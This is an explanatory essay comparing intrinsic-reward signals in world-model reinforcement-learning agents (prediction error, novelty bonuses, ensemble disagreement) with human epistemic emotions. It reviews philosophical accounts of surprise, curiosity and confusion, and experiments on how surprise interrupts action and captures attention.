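# Surprise, curiosity and confusion signals in world-model agents, and whether they are epistemic emotions

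## Agents that predict and emotions about knowledge

Epistemic emotions, such as surprise, curiosity, interest and confusion, are emotions about knowing or not knowing. Some artificial agents compute signals that resemble them. These agents learn to predict what they will observe next, and they generate their own reward for reaching situations that they predicted badly, have not met before, or cannot yet predict with confidence. Engineers call these signals "surprise" and "curiosity", but it is unclear how much the signals have in common with the human emotions.

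Suppose a woman who lives alone walks into her living room and finds a magenta ball on the carpet. She stops, forgets what she came in for, stares at the ball and starts working out how it got there. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes something close to a simulated version of this. An agent explores an empty, square arena with black walls for 500,000 steps, and then a ball appears near the centre in magenta, a colour the agent has never encountered. The agent has no task and earns no points, so its only reward is internal, computed from how far several learned predictions disagree.

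Does the agent's error signal do for the agent what surprise does for the woman? Her surprise changes what she is doing, where she looks, what she keeps in mind and what she plans to do next, all within a second or two. A signal causes an agent-wide redirection when it sets off changes in several of an agent's processes at once. A local bonus, by contrast, affects the agent only because the training code adds it to the reward the agent learns from. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how these agents work.

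### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a camera image, and produces an action, such as a turn to the left. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Some steps also bring a reward, which is a number. Task reward is the reward that the designers tie to the job they want done, such as points in a game. The agent's objective is to maximize the sum of future rewards, usually with distant rewards counting for less. In the agent described below, each further step multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of its full value and one 1,000 steps away for about 5%.

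Most actions earn nothing by themselves, so the agent needs a way to credit an early action for a late reward. Value does this job. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward that the agent can expect to follow from it, judging by past experience. When a reward finally arrives, the algorithm raises the values of the steps that led to it. The textbook rule, Q-learning, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

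where $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the value of action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that followed, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is an error, but an error about reward. From here on, "prediction error" means something else: the measured difference between what a model predicted and what the agent observed. An agent can predict its next image perfectly and still be wrong about the reward.

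In current agents, neural networks represent the policy and the value estimates. A network's output depends on its input and its weights, which are typically millions of adjustable numbers. Learning changes the weights a little at a time, making actions that turned out better than the value estimate more probable. Between updates, the same input produces the same probability for each action. Reward is usually not an input, so it affects behavior only by changing the weights. A reward at step 10 therefore cannot affect the action at step 11 unless the weights are updated between the two steps.

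### Inside a world-model agent

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given its state and action. The best-known agents built around one belong to the Dreamer line. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran its third generation on more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. A successor, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, call Dreamer 4, got its diamonds purely from previously recorded data. That leaves no exploring to reward, so the third generation is the one that matters here. It works like this:

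1. The actor, which is the policy network, picks an action from the agent's current internal state without searching ahead. The agent stores each observation, action and reward in a replay buffer, a large record of past experience.
2. The world model carries a recurrent state $h_t$ from step to step. This is a list of numbers that summarises the history so far, and the model computes it from the previous recurrent state, the previous encoded observation and the previous action.
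3. From $h_t$ alone the model predicts a compact code $z_t$ for the coming image. The prediction is a probability distribution, the prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.
4. The image $x_t$ arrives, and an encoder network uses it to produce a corrected distribution, the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The recurrent state and a sample from the posterior together form the state from which the actor chooses.
5. During training, the algorithm draws sequences from the buffer, repeats steps 2 to 4 on them and measures the gap between posterior and prior as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they part. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. It also trains the model to rebuild the image and to predict the reward.
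6. The actor learns in simulation. Starting from states in the buffer, the world model runs forward on its priors, with no images, for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after that, and the algorithm updates the actor to favour the simulated actions that led to more. The literature calls these runs imagined trajectories, a term that implies nothing beyond simulation.

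Two details of step 5 matter for any comparison with surprise. First, training does not penalize gaps smaller than 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Second, training mostly moves the prior towards the posterior, but it also moves the posterior towards the prior, with a tenth of the weight. This second adjustment trains the encoder to represent the world in more predictable terms, so part of the fall in error over training comes from a change in how the agent encodes what it sees.

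When the ball is placed in the arena, the prior predicts bare floor and the posterior encodes a patch of magenta. The corrected state reaches the actor immediately, so the agent's very next action can change. The actor is responding to the encoded contents of the image rather than to surprise, because the size of the gap between prior and posterior plays no part in its choice. The gap starts to matter when a training batch includes that moment, and it then serves as a loss for training to reduce.

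### Reward that the agent computes for itself

Random action is a poor way to find rare rewards, so researchers added a reward that the agent generates itself. The simplest exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action a small percentage of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest current value. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key, which the player can reach only by following a precise route along ladders and ropes and jumping over a skull. In *Knowledge and surprise*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) cites a figure of about one success in 500,000 attempts for random action sequences, and until the agent succeeds it has no reward to learn from.

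Intrinsic reward fills the silence. It is reward that the agent's own machinery computes, for instance from prediction error, and researchers also call it a bonus. The usual formula, as given in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), is

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

with $r_t^{e}$ for the task reward, $r_t^{i}$ for the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ for the weight on the second. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the key pays 1 point of task reward and a never-visited room produces a bonus of 10. Each then contributes a total reward of 1, and the learning rule treats them alike. Engineers usually fix $\beta$ in advance and tune it by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. So how much a novel room "matters" to the agent, relative to points, is a setting that someone chose.

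*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested random network distillation (RND), which gives an agent a bonus equal to a trained network's error in copying a fixed, randomly initialised network. This error tends to be large for observations unlike those in training. With no task reward, the agents consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. With both the bonus and the task reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses using the same agent. On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did poorly, while the bonus methods reliably reached 2,500 points and often scored higher.

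Burda and colleagues also plotted the RND bonus over the course of one game. Many of the spikes occur when the agent loses a life, narrowly escapes an enemy or picks something up, and the large one at the end occurs when it first handles a torch. A human player might well react at the same moments. The agent, though, stores each spike as a reward and uses it only at the next update.

Nagel makes a similar case for animals. They too can observe little of their environment at once and find food and safety only rarely, so a creature that finds surprise rewarding builds up knowledge before it needs it. She reports that rats returned to their cages after 24 hours without food will explore before eating food left in the open if someone has changed the bedding. The parallel explains well why curiosity might be useful, but it does not show that animals and agents share a mechanism, since a signal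 could produce exploration in many ways.

Most work on intrinsic reward assumes that it needs no mechanism of its own. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed early versions of artificial curiosity, as saying that "the same complex mechanism" used for ordinary goal-directed learning also implements curiosity and boredom. Barto thinks this idea needs clarification. He cautions that a reinforcement-learning agent corresponds to an animal's reward-learning component, not to the whole animal, and that reward signals are only one of the processes involved in motivation. His chapter does not discuss emotion.

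In a Dreamer-type agent, the path from bonus to behaviour is even longer. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 kinds of intrinsic reward into one Dreamer framework. Each bonus module learns from replayed experience but scores simulated trajectories, and those scores train a separate exploration actor. The bonus changes the world model only by changing what the agent observes. Before the ball can attract the agent, training must draw the new images from the buffer, the world model must learn enough about the ball to simulate it, the module must score those simulations highly, and the actor's weights must shift. If the buffer still holds all 500,000 earlier steps and the agent has lived through 1,000 since the ball appeared, a uniform draw picks a step from after the change about once in 500 tries. Kauvar and colleagues attributed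 their baseline agent's slowness to approach the ball to uniform sampling.

Some designs are exceptions to this pattern, and in them a redirection is at least possible. The agent in *Never Give Up* (2020) receives its previous intrinsic reward as a network input, along with its previous action and task reward. This input is included because a bonus that varies in ways the agent cannot predict from states and actions makes its decision problem harder and partly hidden. It also means that the reward can influence the next action without an update in between. Kauvar and colleagues use a curiosity signal to choose which stored experiences the agent trains on, and the robot in *Worth Remembering* (2026) uses prediction error to select which visual details to store in memory.

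### Four emotions and their proposed counterparts

Psychologists' lists of the epistemic emotions differ slightly, but most include surprise, interest and confusion. Curiosity is either listed separately or treated as part of interest.

A loud crash in the next room causes surprise. People stop and turn towards the noise, and the psychologist Paul Silvia writes in *Knowledge Emotions* that afterwards they usually cannot remember what they had been talking about. Curiosity is the desire for a specific piece of missing information, such as the answer to a quiz question that someone half knows. Interest is broader, as when a football fan keeps learning about the game for years for its own sake. Confusion comes from a mismatch that persists, for example when two pages of an assembly manual contradict each other.

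Each of these has a plausible partner among the signals that agents compute.

| Emotion | What brings it on in a person | Proposed counterpart in an agent | What the counterpart measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | An event that differs from what the person expected | Prediction error | The difference between a model's prediction and the observation |
| Curiosity and interest | Missing information, or something new that seems possible to understand | Novelty bonus, such as RND; learning progress | How unlike past experience an observation is; how far a model's error has fallen over a period of training |
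| Confusion | New information that will not fit with what the person knows | Ensemble disagreement | The spread among the predictions of several models trained on the same experience |

This pairing is a hypothesis. Researchers have matched emotions to quantities in learning agents before. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) covers 52 papers on emotion in such agents and discusses intrinsic motivation alongside appraisal, the evaluation of an event that many psychologists think causes an emotion. But a match between triggers is weak, and even those matches are more secure in some rows than in others.

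Surprise and novelty can occur separately in people, which supports giving them separate rows. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* gives the examples of an unknown animal at the zoo, which is novel but not very surprising, and a familiar shirt in the fridge, which is surprising but not novel. An agent with a good world model should show the same difference, with a high novelty bonus for the animal and a high prediction error for the shirt.

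The confusion row looks less well supported. According to Silvia, something new and complex interests people if they think they can understand it and confuses them if they don't. Noordewier and Gocłowska (2023), in *Shared and Unique Features of Epistemic Emotions*, asked people to recall and rate episodes of six such emotions. Both curiosity and confusion were associated with having too little information, but people felt able to deal with the situation when curious and unable to when confused. Ensemble disagreement measures how much the models' predictions differ, not whether the agent will be able to resolve the difference, so on this evidence it could equally represent curiosity. Keller and colleagues do classify it under curiosity, along with prediction error and learning progress.

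## What an epistemic emotion is

Pairing machine signals with epistemic emotions assumes that surprise, curiosity, interest and confusion form a group, which not everyone accepts. To belong to the group, a state must be an emotion, and it must be epistemic in a way that fear and pride are not. In *Epistemic Emotions* (2014), the philosopher Anne Meylan examined ten states that philosophers or psychologists had called epistemic emotions, including surprise, curiosity, interest, trust and the feeling of knowing. Meylan concluded that most of them are not emotions and doubted that the rest had anything epistemic in common.

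### Meylan's doubt

Meylan starts from five features on which theorists of emotion largely agree. A person who has an emotion feels something. The feeling comes with bodily changes, such as blushing, and has a valence, meaning it is pleasant or unpleasant. An emotion also has two objects, one particular and one formal. When Jeanne is afraid of a dog, the dog is the particular object of her fear, and the fear presents it to her as dangerous. Dangerousness, a way of being bad, is the formal object of fear.

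The fifth feature is that people assess emotions as correct or incorrect and as justified or unjustified, but not as satisfied or unsatisfied, which is how they assess desires. Suppose a boy panics when his uncle arrives with a harmless basset hound, because his parents have told him dreadful stories about friendly-looking dogs. His fear is incorrect because the dog is not dangerous, but the stories justify it.

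The feeling of knowing is the sense that one has an answer, which can occur even when the answer won't come to mind. It isn't an epistemic emotion because it lacks a formal object. It is about something, probably one's own state of knowing, but it doesn't present that state as good or bad in any respect. Meylan excludes the feelings of familiarity, certainty and doubt for the same reason. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions*, also treat epistemic feelings separately from epistemic emotions, and connect the feelings with psychological research on metacognition, thinking about one's own thinking.

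Curiosity fails for a different reason. It looks more like a desire because it can be satisfied, for example by learning who won an election. Interest is usually a long-standing disposition. Meylan's example is Cecile, who has loved baroque music since she was ten and remains interested in it while she listens to a soprano and feels other things. Occasionally she feels the interest itself, for example while telling a puzzled aunt why she is going to a conference on a Saturday morning, and Meylan sees no reason to deny that this is an emotion. Surprise does well on most of the list but has a problem with valence, and the dispute over this is described below.

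Meylan proposes sorting emotions into kinds by their formal objects, the properties they present their objects as having. Guilt over an action is a moral emotion because it presents the action as morally bad, so an epistemic emotion should present its object as having some epistemic value. The ultimate epistemic value is usually taken to be truth. Generosity is a moral property because being generous is one way of being morally good, so being surprising or interesting would be an epistemic property only if it were a way of being true. It isn't, since many interesting claims are false, and some are known to be false.

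### A definition in terms of fit

In *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions*, Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock agree with Meylan that the definition should focus on evaluation, but they think the truth requirement is far too strict.

They first reject the philosopher Adam Morton's influential definition of epistemic emotions as those that epistemic success requires. This definition would exclude curiosity, because a scholar who cares only about money and fame could do excellent research without it. Frank Borman, who commanded the first flight around the Moon, said that space did not interest him and that he went to help the United States win the Space Race. The definition is also too broad, because it would make happiness an epistemic emotion, since a person too depressed to do anything can't inquire.

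Their own definition relies on fittingness. An emotion is fitting when the situation merits it. If all 50 sharpshooters in a firing squad miss, the prisoner should be surprised. A student who was warned that the exam would be hard, and didn't study, should not be surprised by a bad mark. Fit is also separate from usefulness. If a demon will kill you unless you fear a harmless potato, then fearing the potato would save your life, but the potato still does not merit fear. With that in place, a state is an epistemic emotion if and only if:

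1. it is an emotion;
2. it is fitting exactly when, and because, some condition holds that involves an epistemic evaluation;
3. this is true of that type of emotion in general, whatever a particular episode happens to be about.

An epistemic evaluation judges how well a mind matches the world, as when someone calls a belief justified or mistaken. Surprise at an event is fitting when the event conflicts with the person's expectations, and saying so criticizes those expectations. Guilt similarly involves a moral evaluation, because it is fitting when one has done wrong. The third clause covers mixed cases, so that surprise at a friend's cruelty is not a moral emotion and guilt about never having learned one's country's history is not an epistemic one.

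This gives them two answers to Meylan. First, the evaluation can be about what the surprised person believed beforehand rather than the surprising event. Second, an evaluation can be epistemic without attributing a kind of truth. The second answer seems decisive. Being justified is not a way of being true, so by Meylan's standard, calling a belief justified would not count as an epistemic evaluation.

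Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock's definition is weaker where it has to separate curiosity from worry. Curiosity about a question is fitting, roughly, when the question has an answer and one is ignorant of it. Worry is fitting when something would be bad and isn't settled. They treat ignorance as a shortcoming, so calling someone ignorant is an evaluation, but they treat "not settled" as a plain description of the worrier's state of mind. Someone waiting for a biopsy result lacks the same knowledge whether she is curious or worried, and it isn't obvious why that lack should count as a shortcoming only when she is curious.

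The feeling of knowing fails the definition's first clause because, as Meylan also holds, it isn't an emotion. Neither paper tests boredom, although psychologists often list it as an epistemic emotion. Boredom is unpleasant, people feel it, and it presents a task or a talk as tedious, so it should pass as an emotion. It probably isn't epistemic on either account, though. Boredom in a queue is fitting if the queue offers nothing worth attending to, and the bored person may have made no mistake and be missing no answer. People often enjoy a favourite song they know by heart, so "boring" doesn't seem to mean "having nothing left to teach".

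### Six emotions compared

Psychologists tend to define epistemic emotions by what triggers them. Noordewier and Gocłowska call a state epistemic when it depends on properties of the information a person encounters, such as novelty or complexity. They include boredom because it comes from a lack of stimulation. They ran two online studies with British participants, analysing 411 people in the first and 392 in the second, a preregistered near-replication. They randomly assigned each person to recall an episode of awe, surprise, curiosity, interest, confusion or boredom. Participants then rated on seven-point scales what had triggered the emotion, how it felt, and what it made them want to do.

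They analysed the ratings in two ways. The first analysis pooled all six emotions and looked for the ratings that correlated most strongly with all the others. In both studies these were valence, arousal, coping potential (the sense of being able to deal with the situation) and the wish to avoid the experience. None of the triggers was among them. The second analysis compared each emotion with the average of the six. The table lists the main differences that appeared in both studies.

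| Emotion | Trigger | Feeling | What the person wanted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awe | More than expected; enough information | Pleasant, energised, able to cope, absorbed, small | Stay with it |
| Surprise | Different from, or more than, expected | Pleasant, energised | Stay with it |
| Curiosity | Too little information | Energised | Explore; stay with it |
| Interest | Enough information | Pleasant, energised, able to cope, absorbed | Explore; stay with it |
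| Confusion | Complex; too little information; different from expected | Unpleasant, low in energy, unable to cope, interrupted, small | Get away |
| Boredom | Familiar, simple, as expected | Unpleasant, low in energy, less able to cope, not absorbed, small | Get away; not explore |

The emotion people recalled accounted for 70% of the variation in their avoidance ratings in the first study and 65% in the second. It accounted for 59% and 51% of the variation in valence ratings, 13% and 7% for novelty, and 16% and 17% for violated expectations. So the six emotions differ far more in how they feel and what they make people want than in their triggers. An agent's prediction error or novelty bonus most resembles the triggers.

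Some of this follows from the study design. The pooled analysis combines people who remembered awe with people who remembered boredom, so any question that separates good experiences from bad ones will correlate with many others. The studies also included no fear, joy or anger for comparison, so they can't show that the central features are specific to epistemic emotions. Noordewier and Gocłowska suggest that comparison for future work.

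Two results were unexpected. Interest was not associated with having too little information, which suggests a general wish to explore rather than a search for one missing fact. Surprise did not reliably stand out as interrupting, as people rated all six emotions as fairly interrupting and confusion as the most. Recall may be a poor way to study surprise, which is brief and easily blends in memory with whatever came next.

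### Whether surprise is an emotion

The argument that surprise is not an emotion rests on valence. Emotions are pleasant, like joy, or unpleasant, like fear, whereas surprise can be either or neither. The psychologist Andrew Ortony's *Are All “Basic Emotions” Emotions?* makes a similar argument. It proposes three necessary conditions for a state to be an emotion and concludes that surprise does not meet them. Many theorists nevertheless count surprise among the basic emotions, the ones that evolution is supposed to have built in.

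Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel explain in *Surprise* that an unexpected present produces a pleasant surprise and an unexpected failure an unpleasant one, but an unexpected solution to a quiz question may produce a surprise that is neither. The simplest explanation is that two processes run in parallel. One detects that the event was unexpected. The other, which may not occur at all, evaluates whether the event is good or bad for the person. On this account, any pleasure or displeasure comes from the evaluation, and it blends with the surprise so quickly that the two feel like one experience.

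There are several replies:

- Neta and Kim, in *Surprise as an Emotion*, deny that surprise is free of valence. They draw on a large body of experimental work to argue that it is either positive or negative, rather than neither.
- Meylan blames a theory for the supposed neutral cases. If surprise were just the noticing of a mismatch between expectation and event, then neutral mismatches would make neutral surprises. But suppose you press the button for a lift, it doesn't come, and you take the stairs. There was a mismatch, yet you wouldn't call yourself surprised. So surprise is more than mismatch, and the reason for believing in neutral surprises disappears.
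- Reisenzein and colleagues, having set out the case against surprise, doubt that it is strong enough. Surprise is an ingredient of disappointment and relief, which everyone accepts as emotions, and most emotions are stronger when their cause is unexpected. The mechanism behind surprise compares new beliefs with old ones, and the mechanism behind pleasant and unpleasant emotions presumably compares new beliefs with desires. Both work automatically and unconsciously, apparently on the same inputs. If the two are that closely connected, there is good theoretical reason to group their products together.

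Meylan's reply is the weakest. The lift example shows at most that some mismatches produce no surprise, and a mismatch theorist can accept this by requiring the mismatch to be large enough, as Reisenzein and colleagues do. The example doesn't show that the quiz solver's surprise was actually pleasant. Neta and Kim's reply addresses the argument directly, but it may not answer the two-process version. If an evaluation nearly always accompanies surprise, people will nearly always report a pleasant or unpleasant surprise, even if surprise itself is neutral.

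A better candidate for a valence that belongs to surprise is the mild unpleasantness of not knowing what is going on. Work that Noordewier and Gocłowska discuss suggests that the first moment of surprise may feel this way, and that whether the event is good or bad affects the experience only once the person has made sense of it. Noordewier and Gocłowska's own participants rated surprise as fairly pleasant, but they were looking back on events they already understood, and English speakers tend to use "surprise" for nice things.

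If "every emotion has a valence" is a proposal about how to use the word "emotion", then evidence about surprise can show only whether surprise fits that definition. Someone who instead defines emotions by mechanism, as Reisenzein and colleagues suggest, could accept all the facts above and still call surprise an emotion.

### What these states are about

Surprise at a crash in the next room might be about the crash, or about one's own mistaken expectation of quiet. Likewise, curiosity could be about the world or about a gap in one's own knowledge. If epistemic emotions are about oneself in this way, they are metacognitive, and only a creature that can represent its own mind could have them.

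The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects that reading and holds that epistemic emotions are first-order, meaning that they are about the world. Carruthers and Williams (2019) make the argument for animals in *Comparative Metacognition*, where they distinguish controlling a mental process from representing it. Attention controls what a person perceives, but it isn't a thought about perception. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought, and "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a higher-order one. A state has to be higher-order to be metacognitive, though the representation can be crude.

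Their main example is an experiment that researchers often cite as evidence that monkeys know when they are unsure. A macaque has to judge, for instance, which of two lines is longer. A right answer earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a dull wait. The animal can also press a symbol to skip to the next trial, and macaques do this more often as the judgment gets harder. Carruthers and Williams think the animals are estimating risk, and skip hard choices because these will probably end in a wait. Capuchin monkeys at first didn't use the skip symbol sensibly, and some took this to mean that they lacked metacognition. But with two options, a guess is right half the time. When experimenters raised the number of options to six, cutting the chance of a lucky guess to below 20%, the capuchins began to skip.

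In a human study by Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and others, people did a skipping task like the monkeys' and also stated how confident they were in their judgments. If both tasks relied on monitoring one's own uncertainty, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic adults matched the comparison group on the skipping task but did worse on the stated judgments. Carruthers and Williams concede that there could be two unrelated kinds of metacognition, implicit and explicit, though they see little reason to believe in the implicit kind.

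### Curiosity as a desire to know or as a question

Curiosity is the most disputed case. On the traditional analysis, it is a desire to know. Haziza (2022) defends this analysis in *Curious to Know*, after correcting three faults in the simple version. First, someone who needs medicine may want to know whether the pharmacy is open without being curious about it, so the desire has to be for knowledge for its own sake. Second, people can want to keep knowledge they already have, so it must be a desire to *come* to know. Third, someone can be curious about the contents of a box after being told that learning them is fatal, so other desires can outweigh it. On this account, curiosity about a question is an intrinsic desire to come to know its answer, which stronger desires can override.

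Much of Haziza's evidence comes from language. "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know why" sounds contradictory. "I'm curious to meet the new neighbour" sounds fine, but "I'm curious to go to sleep" is odd unless the speaker hopes to find something out by sleeping.

Carruthers, Jane Friedman and, in part, Dennis Whitcomb hold the rival view that the content of curiosity is a question. A belief's content is a proposition, such as that the food is in box B, while curiosity's content is something like *where the food is*, which doesn't refer to knowing. Carruthers and Williams describe a monkey that has watched someone hide food in one of two places without seeing which. Its failure to retrieve the location triggers a state with the content *whether the food is in A or in B*. This state drives the monkey to look, and usually stays active until the monkey forms a belief that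 answers the question. The monkey's ignorance causes the state, but the monkey doesn't have to represent its ignorance.

The main argument for the question view is about animals and infants:

1. Many animals and very young infants are curious.
2. A desire to know is a desire about one's own knowledge, so having one requires the ability to represent knowledge.
3. Many of these creatures lack that ability.
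4. So curiosity is not a desire to know.

There is a fair amount of behavioural evidence for the first premise. Pigeons will accept less food in return for learning a few seconds early whether any is coming. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface, and those who have seen one apparently hang in the air will drop it repeatedly. The infants seem to be testing the specific expectation that the object violated.

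Haziza disputes both the first premise and the third. People call a cat curious, but they also say that it wants to look out of the window, and wanting to look is a desire about one's own perception. If everyday talk is good evidence that the cat is curious, it is also good evidence that the cat has this desire. On the third premise, both sides agree that a curious animal can detect when it lacks a piece of knowledge and can act to get it. Haziza thinks that is enough, because a creature that reliably detects whether something is the case, and reliably brings it about when it isn't, can desire that thing without having a concept of it.

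The disagreement is about whether responding reliably to one's own ignorance counts as representing it. Haziza's standard is generous enough to include a thermostat, which detects when a room is cold and acts to warm it, so the standard needs a further account of what makes something an agent. Carruthers and Williams consistently apply a stricter standard. On their view, an animal that does one thing when it remembers and another when it doesn't has shown only that it has a memory.

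Carruthers and Williams also respond to Haziza's linguistic argument, which relies on adults finding "curious, but with no desire to know" contradictory. On their account, children understand wanting and thinking early, and probably build the concept of curiosity out of those two, as something like wanting to think. The phrase would then sound contradictory because of how adults conceive of curiosity, whatever curiosity is actually like. This explanation is speculative, but it weakens Haziza's argument. Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment in which people search for information while doing a second task that requires judging their own confidence. If searching is metacognitive, that task should disrupt it more than an equally hard task of another sort.

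Carruthers's view is compatible with the fittingness definition. Surprise at a crash next door could be fitting because one's expectations were faulty, even if the surprise is only about the crash. Carruthers's view is harder to combine with Meylan's view of curiosity, because Carruthers and Williams describe curiosity as an emotion-like state that a belief can satisfy, whereas Meylan holds that emotions cannot be satisfied.

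For a machine, the positions would require the following.

| Position | What the machine would need |
|---|---|
| Meylan | A felt, pleasant or unpleasant state that presents something to it as, for example, surprising or interesting |
| Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock | An emotion that is fitting because the machine's expectations were wrong or its knowledge falls short |
| Noordewier and Gocłowska | A reaction to properties of information that varies in pleasantness, arousal, sense of coping and urge to stay or leave |
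| Ortony | A state that is good or bad for the machine in itself, whatever event caused it |
| Neta and Kim | For surprise, a reaction to the unexpected that is positive or negative |
| Reisenzein and colleagues | For surprise, a check of new beliefs against old ones that works closely with a check against desires |
| Metacognitive view | A representation of its own knowledge, ignorance or uncertainty |
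| Carruthers and Williams | For curiosity, a motivating state whose content is a question about the world, normally active until an answer arrives |
| Haziza | For curiosity, an intrinsic desire to come to know, without necessarily having a concept of knowledge |

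## How surprise redirects a person, and a test for agents

Theorists disagree about whether surprise is an emotion, but they mostly agree about what it does. An unexpected event interrupts what people are doing, draws their gaze and makes them look for an explanation. The cognitive-evolutionary model, published by Wulf-Uwe Meyer, Rainer Reisenzein and Achim Schützwohl in 1997, describes this process step by step. In *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise*, Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl (2017) reviewed the evidence and judged that most of the model's assumptions had held up. Two of these three reviewers had helped build the model, so the main experiments are worth examining individually.

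### From mismatch to new belief

The model starts from schemas, which are organised sets of beliefs about how things normally go. A person's schema for her own living room includes a sofa and a carpet but no magenta ball. The schemas active at a given moment make up her picture of the present situation and of what will happen next. When she finds the ball, the model describes the following stages:

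1. An inborn mechanism compares the active schemas with incoming information. It does this all the time, without effort or awareness.
2. When the two conflict, the mechanism produces a signal. The signal resembles a sensation more than a statement. Its quality marks that there is a mismatch and its strength marks how large the mismatch is, but it carries nothing about balls or carpets. The model identifies surprise with this signal.
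3. If the signal is too weak, nothing more happens. Above a threshold, the next three stages follow automatically, whether she wants them to or not.
4. Her current train of thought or action stops.
5. Her attention moves to the ball and stays there for a while.
6. She becomes conscious of the signal as a feeling of surprise. The feeling makes the mismatch available throughout her mind and gives her a motive to find out what caused it.
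7. She analyses the event. She checks that she saw correctly, looks for a cause, and works out whether the ball is good or bad for her and whether she needs to do anything. This takes effort, and how long she keeps at it depends on the time she has and on what she expects to gain.
8. If necessary, she revises her beliefs, for instance by adding that her neighbour's child has a key. She can then deal with the next stray toy much faster.

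### One white word among black ones

Most of the experiments use the repetition-change paradigm, in which people see similar things many times and then, without warning, something different. In *Surprise and Schema Strength*, Schützwohl (1997) showed 130 students two words on a screen, one above the other. Half a second later a dot flashed above or below the words, and the student pressed one of two keys to show which. The words were irrelevant to the task. For about half the students, both words appeared in black on white until the 3rd, 13th, 23rd or 33rd trial, when one of them appeared in white on black. The other students saw one white-on-black word in every trial.

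The change slowed the students' responses to the dot by 30 milliseconds (ms) when it came on trial 3, a delay too small to be statistically reliable, and by 157 ms on trial 13, 269 ms on trial 23 and 245 ms on trial 33. Students who had seen such words all along did not slow down. Afterwards, 39% of the surprised students could recall the odd word and 8% the ordinary one beside it. In the comparison group, the figures were 8% and 6%.

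Schützwohl attributes the growing delay to stage 8, since a belief that has held for 23 trials is harder to revise than one that has held for two. Two further experiments support this. In the first, the font of the other word either changed from trial to trial, which should have loosened students' expectations, or stayed the same, which should have tightened them. The white-on-black word caused a delay of 111 ms after varied fonts and 270 ms after constant ones. In the second, students estimated how long they had spent on each stage of dealing with the change. Those who had seen 32 ordinary trials reported spending longer revising their expectations than those who had seen two, and there was no reliable difference for the other stages. Recall of the odd word did not depend on how many trials had come before it, so the delay and the memory benefit are partly separate effects.

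When Schützwohl kept showing a white-on-black word for nine more trials, students' response times also returned to normal on the next trial, however long the uniform series had been. He contrasts this with simple neural networks, which should recover gradually because they change their connections by a small, fixed amount each time. The contrast still applies to an agent's weights, but less clearly to the agent as a whole, because an agent with a recurrent state can adjust to something new within an episode while its weights stay the same.

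### Stopping, looking and searching for a cause

A slow key press doesn't prove that surprise interrupted an action, since the person may have started late. To test for interruption directly, Horstmann (2006), in *Latency and duration of the action interruption in surprise*, had people tap two keys alternately, about eight times a second. A letter T told them to start or continue, and a letter H told them to stop. At the end of the experiment, while they were tapping, one to eight new objects appeared on the screen without warning, at the same moment as another T.

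Across four experiments with 95 people, an average of 78% stopped tapping, although the T meant they should continue. They stopped after an average of 214 ms and paused for about a second. The average pause was probably longer than that, because the trial ended after 1.4 seconds, before some people had resumed. In the first experiment, people took 316 ms to stop deliberately in response to an H but only about 220 ms to stop when surprised, which suggests that the surprise interruption involved no decision. It was also too slow to be a startle reflex, since people blink at a sudden loud noise within about 50 ms. A single object stopped only 4 of 12 people, compared with 9 of 12 for four different objects. Horstmann thinks a single object is so quick to inspect that many pauses were too short to count.

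Horstmann doubts that the tapping stopped only because attention had gone elsewhere, since tapping doesn't depend on vision and people can do it while thinking about something else. But he grants that an unexpected event might take up enough attention to disrupt even automatic actions.

Eye-tracking experiments by Horstmann and Herwig, which Reisenzein and colleagues review, found that people's gaze reaches a surprising item after about 400 ms on average and stays there longer than on an unsurprising one. People also tend to miss things that appear immediately after a surprising event. These latencies make the model's order plausible, with interruption first and attention second, but they don't establish it. They come from different experiments with different events, and Horstmann chose objects appearing in empty space because people should detect those fastest.

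When Horstmann and Becker showed participants a changed stimulus for only 100 ms, most reported seeing the change, but it neither drew their attention nor slowed them down. Reisenzein and colleagues take this as evidence for the check in stage 7, since people could not verify something that had already disappeared. If they are right, some verification must happen before the interruption or be able to cancel it, which would make the interruption less automatic than stage 3 implies.

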